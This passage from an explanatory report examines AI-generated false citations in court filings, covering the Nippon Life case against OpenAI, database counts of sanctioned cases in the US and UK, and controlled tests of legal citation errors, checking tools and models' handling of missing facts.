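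David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Bayles that licensing protects consumers but can also protect lawyers' incomes. He thinks policymakers should compare an imperfect tool with the help people would otherwise get, which is often none. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts has answered this kind of argument by saying that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". Both are right about some users, but a ban would apply to all of them. The order Nippon Life wants could stop ChatGPT from helping an Illinois tenant answer an eviction notice because it had helped Dela Torre file a hopeless motion.

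A claim about how OpenAI designed the product could be narrower. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability, and that ChatGPT lacked a threshold between explaining law and practising it. (The article also says the complaint argues that advertising about the bar exam misled Dela Torre, but the complaint mentions ChatGPT's exam score only to add that ChatGPT has no licence.) A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026), expects Nippon Life to focus on design partly because of Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Plaintiffs used that strategy in two successful cases against Meta over harm to children. OpenAI would have trouble relying on Section 230 anyway, because ChatGPT composes its own answers.

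If the threshold meant refusing every question about a user's own case, it would deny help to much the same people as a ban. A court could require less. For example, when someone uploads a lawyer's letter saying that a signed release ends the matter, the program could explain what a release does, say which facts might undo one, and suggest asking a second lawyer before filing anything. Dela Torre could still have gone ahead, but the program would have warned her as well as her lawyer.

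## What the counts of cases show

Cases like Mata and Khan show how false law reaches a court, but not how often. Lawyers, judges and journalists who want a number usually use the database of Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It listed an estimated 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

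### How a decision gets into the database

While discussing the limits of language models in law in April 2025, Charlotin realised that there was little data on hallucinations and began to collect decisions in a database. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. Under his published rules, a decision qualifies if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough. The database does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

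Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that a party had used AI, which he describes as a judgement call. An entry can rely heavily on his own checks. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, a January 2026 decision from Kansas, the court warned a plaintiff without a lawyer but did not establish whether the brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin notes in the entry that his own citation checker, PelAIkan, found at least two.

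Each entry is one ruling, however many false citations or people it involves. Mata has one entry, although the lawyers cited many false authorities. A California dispute, That Xiong v. Minga Wofford, has two because the court dealt with the problem in January 2026 and again in May.

In October 2026, when the database held 2,203 matters, Demir found that 933 of them, or 42 percent, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Many of these filings also contained invented cases. Such errors probably occur in more than 42 percent of all false filings, because they are harder to spot than invented cases.

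### Growth in the United States

About two thirds of the entries are American, partly because American court records are easier to get. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The remaining entries, about 20, involved experts, judges, prosecutors or others.

People without lawyers have made up a similar share of American entries since at least 2025. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) counted 308 of 524 (59 percent) for 2025 and 405 of 668 (61 percent) for 2026 up to 27 July.

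| Year of decision | All American entries (Langham, 27 July 2026) | Entries involving lawyers (Vaquill, 12 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 to date | 668 | 361 |

The jump in recorded cases between 2024 and 2025 is too large for better searching alone to explain, but Charlotin did not start collecting until 2025 and may have missed more of the older decisions.

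Growth has since slowed. Around May 2026, Charlotin said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the list had seemed to grow exponentially the previous autumn but had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. In November he gave Robert worldwide figures of 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

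Some of that decline may disappear, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025. By October 2026 it held 939 dated before 2026, almost a third more. The third quarter's 376 is also close to the quarterly figure he reported in May, when the first quarter was about as recent as the third quarter was in November. The fourth quarter looks low, since 117 decisions in almost eight weeks would mean about 200 for the whole quarter, but it also has the most decisions still to be found.

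### What courts did, and which tools they named

The outcomes range from no action to dismissal of the case. Some orders between these extremes are unusual. An Israeli court refused to award a winning party its legal costs, and a federal court in Florida ordered costs of $7,000 and a talk to bar associations or law students about the experience.

Most American entries involve no payment. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 entries that involved lawyers. The median among those 158 was $3,000, far below the record payment in Couvrette. The amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The database marks 116 of the 587 as having led to a professional sanction.

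The numbers in Langham's article do not support its conclusion that judges are losing patience. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 American entries for 2025, or 19 percent, and in 58 of the 668 for 2026, or 9 percent. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11 percent to 3 percent. Some of the 2026 cases were still open in July, with lawyers under orders to explain themselves, so the 2026 percentages may rise. Judges may also have begun to write about smaller errors that deserve only a warning.

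For most of the errors, the program is unknown. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", while only 117 name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity. These counts don't rank the programs by reliability, because a program that most lawyers use would probably top the list even if it erred less often than its competitors. Lawyers may also be more willing to name a famous chatbot than an expensive research service whose output they were supposed to check.

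### Which lawyers file false citations

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses the database to study the American lawyers involved. The study, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, covers court orders from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. Pfefferkorn excluded 160 cases involving self-represented litigants, then removed errors and a duplicate, leaving 114 cases. Pfefferkorn then read the orders, identified the lawyers and looked up the size of their firms.

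The 114 cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Sixty-five were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, which together made up 90 percent of the total. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant's in 31 percent. The rest, such as bankruptcy and probate matters, fit neither label. Courts had identified the tool in 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

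Pfefferkorn attributes this to the heavy caseloads and limited support of lawyers in small practices, which make AI attractive and checking difficult. This is believable, and large firms often have staff who check citations. But Pfefferkorn also describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so most firms in the sample would be small even if size made no difference. To show that small firms are more prone to these errors, one would have to compare their 90 percent share of the sample with their share of court filings, and ideally of filings written with AI. A few people also have a large effect on a sample of this size; one family-court lawyer accounted for four cases in 30 days.

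### Counting British cases

Matthew Lee, a barrister in London, keeps a separate list of UK cases. In February 2025, Lee knew of two or three cases and expected better technology to solve the problem soon. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) lists 76 cases as of early September 2026, and the count reached 100 eight weeks later.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally divides its entries by court. Since there are 100 entries, each count is also a percentage.

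| Court or tribunal | Entries |
|---|---|
| Employment Tribunal | 24 |
| First-tier Tribunal | 21 |
| High Court | 17 |
| Upper Tribunal | 16 |
| UK Intellectual Property Office, including appeals | 7 |
| County Court | 5 |
| Family Court | 3 |
| Sheriff Appeal Court (Scotland) | 2 |
| Five others, with one entry each | 5 |

Sixty-four entries fall in Lee's category for litigants in person, 18 involve lawyers or law firms, and 18 are mixed or unclear. The first category includes companies without a lawyer and lawyers who represent themselves, so it differs slightly from the American one.

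Lee warns that the list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and that listing a case does not establish that anyone used AI. Lee also says the shares do not show which group makes more mistakes. Employment tribunals may have the most cases because many people appear there without lawyers, or because their decisions are easy to find online.

A third count is much smaller. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which the Guardian reported on 26 November. The Bureau found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee had added almost as many entries in eight weeks.

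The two counts cover different things. Lee includes Scotland and suspected errors, and may add a decision long after a judge wrote it. The Bureau's search included problems unrelated to false law, such as a police officer asking Copilot to write a "tear-jerking" victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence. Neither number is wrong, but readers learn little from a headline that gives one without saying what it counts.

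### Why the counts are not error rates

The error rate for court filings written with AI is the number that contain false law divided by the total number written with AI. The databases can't be used to calculate this rate because they include only some of the filings that contain false law and don't record the total number of filings written with AI.

The counts miss some false filings because nobody noticed the error, or because an opponent pointed it out and the filer withdrew the filing before a judge wrote about it. Others led to an order that no database collected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that state trial courts handle the vast majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Of the 11 opinions, eight came from federal trial courts and one from a state trial court.

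In June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, about 68 percent of them federal. Among decisions that carried a warning notice, the federal share was 76 percent on Lexis and 81 percent on Westlaw. Federal judges probably publish more of what they find, so these figures are weak evidence that federal filings contain more errors.

The counts may also include some errors that AI did not cause. Liu and colleagues cite a federal case from 2009, long before ChatGPT, that involved a made-up citation, though they describe such fabrications as rare. Where an entry lists the AI tool only as "Implied", a person may have misremembered a case or copied it from someone else. It is hard to say how many more errors there are now without a count of the false citations that lawyers wrote before 2023.

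The number of AI-assisted filings is even harder to find, because most courts do not record AI use. Surveys suggest it is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

The best partial estimate comes from *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed in American federal courts between 2008 and 2025. The share in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards. Cohen-Sasson then scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary.

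Some people write this way without AI, so Cohen-Sasson used complaints from before ChatGPT as a baseline. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points. The method misses people who edited the output heavily or used AI only for research. The complaints also come from two broad categories of case, and a complaint is only the first document in a lawsuit. Dividing Charlotin's entries by this estimate would therefore give a meaningless number.

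### How known cases can rise while filings improve

The number of known cases is the product of three things:

known cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing false law × share of those that a court notices and reports

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Share containing false law | 5% | 2.5% | 3% |
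| Filings containing false law | 500 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Share noticed and reported | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Known cases | 20 | 200 | 144 |

Known cases rise tenfold between the first and second years, even though the error rate halves. People file eight times as many AI-assisted documents, so four times as many filings contain false law, which adds to the courts' burden. The share of these filings that courts report also grows to two and a half times its earlier level.

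In the third year, known cases fall by more than a quarter while both the error rate and the number of false filings rise. Judges might have grown tired of writing about invented cases, or the errors might have become harder to spot. The real decline in known cases in 2026 could have a similar cause, or Charlotin could be right that the models have improved. It is impossible to tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

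### Comparisons that work and comparisons that do not

The database shows that known cases are a very small part of litigation. Cohen-Sasson's figures imply about 151,000 new federal civil cases a year since ChatGPT's release, excluding prisoners' petitions. Even if all 524 American entries for 2025 had come from those courts, that would be about one for every 290 new cases. Social Science Space called an earlier total of 719 a drop in the ocean of American litigation, and Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". His opinion deserves some weight because he also offers a tool for detecting hallucinations and would benefit commercially if the problem were larger. But his comment concerns all litigation, and the risk for someone who files a chatbot's answer unchecked could be far higher.

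Self-represented litigants account for about 60 percent of American entries but bring about 17 percent of federal civil cases. If the federal entries split roughly as the rest do, courts report false law more often per case when a party has no lawyer. The counts do not show whether this is because self-represented litigants check AI output less carefully than lawyers do, because they use AI more, or because judges and opponents examine their filings more closely.

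Case counts are less reliable for comparing countries. The United States has many more recorded cases than the United Kingdom, but it also has more lawsuits and more accessible records. A country with no recorded cases may have careful lawyers, or its courts may publish little.

The data are more useful for questions about the known cases, such as how often courts fine lawyers after finding false law in a filing. In most of the American cases, the court did not order payment. The data do not measure how likely a court is to notice an invented case.

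## Error rates measured in controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers choose the questions and check the answers, so they can calculate an error rate, which cannot be done from the databases of court cases. The rate applies to the models, questions and scoring they used, and legal tests differ widely in all three.

### Early results

For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked publicly available models about American federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports the hallucination rates as 58 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for Llama 2, an early model from Meta. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so these figures are out of date.

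In one task, a model received a decision's citation and year and had to state the decision's main holding. Dahl's team asked each question twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers conflicted. This method misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer both times. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers in Westlaw. Dahl's team had found no conflict for 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 answers were consistent but wrong.

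Models of that period were also much worse with precedents than with statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote exam essays, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent in the 189 answers. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 67 percent were false, compared with 15 percent of the 2,575 mentions of laws. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, since an article of a civil code appears in far more texts than an ordinary judgment.

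The same study shows that a low error rate can mislead, because a model that cites almost nothing has few chances to cite something false. Without sample answers or other help, GPT-4o got 12 percent of its mentions of laws and precedents wrong, and o3 got 35 percent wrong. But o3 mentioned them more than six times as often, and the examiners gave it an average of 30 marks out of 100, against 16 for GPT-4o.

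### Citations in drafted documents

Liu and colleagues ran a test that more closely resembles what happens before a bad filing. They took court filings known to contain AI hallucinations and wrote prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's view that a plaintiff can afford the court fees. It includes the plaintiff's reasons. The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each once the default in the free version.

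The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25 percent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 GPT-4o model but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

Newer models cite less famous cases, which may partly explain the rise. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was 105. But GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and had the lowest error rates, so obscurity cannot be the whole explanation. Newer models also include more citations in each document, so their briefs can contain as many false citations as an older model's, even if the error rate per citation is lower.

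For these rates, the researchers counted a citation as false only if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. They did not check quotations, page numbers or whether the case supported the argument, so the two cases that Steven Howe misdescribed in Farris would have counted as correct. The full error rate must be higher, and it could be much higher because courts often find real authorities cited for points they do not support.

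The prompts may have raised the measured error rate, because they came from filings that had already gone wrong and may over-represent subjects on which models do badly. The test covered only ChatGPT, and other companies' models may have different error rates.

### From one citation to a whole brief

A rate of 6.57 percent may sound tolerable, but a brief contains many citations. If each citation has the same chance p of being false, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one false citation among 20 is:

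1 − (1 − p)^20

At GPT-4o's rate of 1.23 percent, about 22 percent of briefs would contain a false citation. At GPT-5.1's rate, about 74 percent would.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. If the law does not support an argument, there may be no real case to cite for it, and a model that keeps writing is likely to invent several. When Schwartz asked for decisions on a losing argument in Mata, ChatGPT supplied one invented case after another. A model also builds on what it has written, so an invented case early in a brief can lead to more false statements later. A brief on a familiar subject may contain no errors.

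Clustering of this kind would mean that fewer briefs contained false citations, but the affected briefs would contain more of them. If every affected brief had ten false citations out of 20, an overall rate of 6.57 percent would mean that only about 13 percent of briefs contained any. The average would be 1.3 false citations per brief with or without clustering. The 15 invented cases in Couvrette and the seven in Lynch's appeal brief in Georgia suggest that errors do cluster, but courts are also more likely to notice a brief with many errors. A lawyer who finds one false citation in a draft has good reason to distrust the rest.

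### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch false citations, using a collection of 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 were model-written holdings from Dahl's study. They ran the AI checkers on 390 of the excerpts. The checkers could search CourtListener and the web and read the decisions they found.

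Two measures describe how well a checker did. Recall is the share of the errors that it found. Precision is the share of its warnings that were right. The F1 score combines them, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors (recall), but only 40.8 percent of the errors it reported were real (precision), which gives an F1 score of 55.0 percent. It raised roughly 120 false alarms for every 100 actual errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had the best F1 score, 68.8 percent, when it ran on Opus 4.8. It found about 63 of every 100 errors and raised only about 20 false alarms.

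Claude Code has the better F1 score, but the best choice depends on the user. A lawyer about to file a brief may prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, while a missed error can lead to a sanction. A court that wants to question a lawyer about a citation needs warnings it can rely on. People without Westlaw are in the worst position, since they may be unable to tell a false alarm from a real error and may delete a good authority.

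The results also varied by type of error.

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 84% |
| Misquotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misrepresented content | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page reference | 53% | 4% |

The perfect score for non-existent citations is less impressive than it looks, because these citations were easier to spot than the ones ChatGPT invented in Mata. The researchers combined random numbers with law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", while ChatGPT used real reports and plausible volume numbers. The planted misquotations were harder to spot than many real ones, because the researchers changed only a word or two and kept the meaning.

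Many false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, marked 66 percent of them as false, apparently because it treated a failed search as proof that the citation was false. GPT-5 marked 25 percent as false and confirmed 40 in other ways, such as finding another decision that cited the same case. But GPT-5 was slow, averaging 15 steps per excerpt even though half the excerpts had at most two citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 30 percent of the excerpts.

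Some apparent false alarms turned out to be mistakes that lawyers had made themselves years earlier. The briefs contained more than ten such slips, including "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe and a citation to volume 216 of a report for a case in volume 276. The researchers found these only because GPT-5 had flagged them, so the number is not a full count of human error. A wrong reference in a modern brief is therefore not proof of AI use.

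Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether seven models could check short descriptions of recent decisions by New York's highest court against the full text. Some descriptions were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and others added something the decision did not mention. On average, the models accepted as supported 4.3 percent of the descriptions that contradicted the decision and 15.4 percent of those that added something.

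Llama 3.3 accounts for much of the second figure because it accepted almost half of the unsupported descriptions. The other six models accepted about 10 percent on average, more than twice their rate for contradictions. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, at 3.7 percent, but it may have been helped by the researchers' use of it to extract the real examples on which they modelled the test.

Some of these errors are debatable. One description said that an appeal involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision mentioned only the section of the traffic law that covers this offence, so the researchers marked the description as unsupported, although most lawyers would accept it as accurate. But the models' tendency to add information from outside the decision is risky when a lawyer needs to know what a particular court wrote.

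### When none of the options is right

In Demir's test, described earlier, six text-generating models often chose a holding even when every one on the list was wrong. The rate ranged from 38 percent of those questions for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86 percent for GPT-4o-mini. When the right holding was listed, each model wrongly answered "none" less than 8 percent of the time.

The models had to reply with only a letter, so they could not add a doubt or a warning as they might in a conversation. They were also small or inexpensive and did little reasoning, but more reasoning might not solve the problem. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which extra training in reasoning made models 24 percent worse, on average, at declining questions they could not answer.

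A model's stated confidence may not help much in spotting its errors. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, state its confidence in its answers. When none of the holdings offered was correct and the model chose one anyway, its average stated confidence was 91 percent.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in only 30 percent of the questions where none was right. But it also answered "none" in 26 percent of the questions where one was right, so a lawyer using it would often search for an authority that was already on the list.

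Gemini alone gave a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of the questions, but the figure fell to 9.4 percent when Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed. This check also raised the share of questions sent needlessly to a person from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. A law firm may accept that extra work in return for fewer errors, but someone without a lawyer has nobody to send the questions to.

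### Vague facts and mistaken premises

Test questions usually contain the relevant facts in a sensible order because someone with legal training wrote them. Lou and Shin argue that such tests overstate how well AI would serve people without lawyers, who may leave out an important fact or bury it in a long story. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares eight systems that search before answering and reports that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those typical of citizens or officials.

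*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what people leave out when they describe a legal problem. Sixteen students, half of them studying law, read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory as if asking for legal advice. The law students included 87 percent of the facts the dispute depended on. The other students included 68 percent, although their descriptions were almost as long. The experiment was small, and people know their own disputes better than a case they have just read, but they may still not know which facts matter. In a case like Khan's, the date of notice could seem unimportant to anyone who had not read section 383.

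The researchers then gave three advanced models questions with essential facts missing. Only 4 to 7 percent of the answers mentioned that facts were missing. Between 34 and 41 percent simply predicted the verdict, and 20 to 32 percent gave general advice without explaining why the missing facts mattered.

A larger test used 432 Chinese judgments. For each judgment, the researchers prepared one complete consultation and one that left out the decisive facts. They asked ten models to predict whether the court had granted each claim, and told them to ask questions if they needed to. The scores below measure agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

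| Model | Facts missing | After asking questions | All facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Asking questions helped these models only when the questions recovered missing facts. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.56 after such questions and 0.39 after other questions. The second score was lower than its score when it asked none. Even when instructed to ask questions, it asked no useful ones in about a quarter of the consultations.

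A model wrote the conversations, legal experts corrected them, and another model played the client and answered cooperatively. A real client might misunderstand a question or not know the answer. Predicting a verdict is also harder than explaining a rule, as shown by the scores when all the facts were provided.

There is less evidence on mistaken premises, and it is more mixed. Taranukhin and Shwartz note that the models in Dahl's study tended to accept false premises in a question. The paid research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 often corrected them, but the test included only 22 such questions. Demir cites an experiment in which researchers told models to stop if the facts gave no basis for an argument, and most models wrote one anyway. Something similar may have happened to Khan, if he asked for a reply to the Commission's objection.

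Lou and Shin think models will likely build on a layperson's wrong idea of the law, but they did not test this. They instead added typing errors and irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell, and their ranking changed. The models were old by 2026, and a description of scenery is easier to ignore than a layperson's long account of an unfair boss.

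### Models from late 2026

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models, including some of the newest, on 500 Thai legal questions based on real court decisions. Each model had to give a verdict, its reasoning and the sections of law it relied on. AI graders calibrated against human examiners marked the answers out of 10 using the Thai bar exam's rules.

| Model | From memory | With a search tool | With the right sections supplied |
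|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

Scores of 7.0 to 7.8 count as "good" on the Thai scale, and the Claude models got theirs without extended reasoning. A search tool raised all four scores, but by only about 0.4 for the Claude and GPT models, which could already recall much of the law without it. Small models that anyone can download did far worse, and some never used the search tool.

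The last column of the table shows how well the models apply the right law once they have it, which is where Khan's argument failed. The 13 commercial models in the test reached the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of the answers where they had the correct statute, so even the best of them got about one verdict in twelve wrong.

The study also measured the harm from using the wrong version of a statute. In one case, a woman claimed a social security payment after her sister died. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the law then in force did not allow siblings to inherit the payment. Parliament added siblings in 2015. A model given today's text answered that the woman should receive the money, but it answered correctly when given the older text. Both answers cite the same section number, so checking that the section exists would not reveal the mistake. About half of the 156,650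 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite law that has since changed.

The Thai questions depend mainly on statutes, so the scores do not measure how often these models would invent a court decision. The drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues included no model later than GPT-5.1, and Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from 2024. Neither study gives a rate of false American citations for Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.
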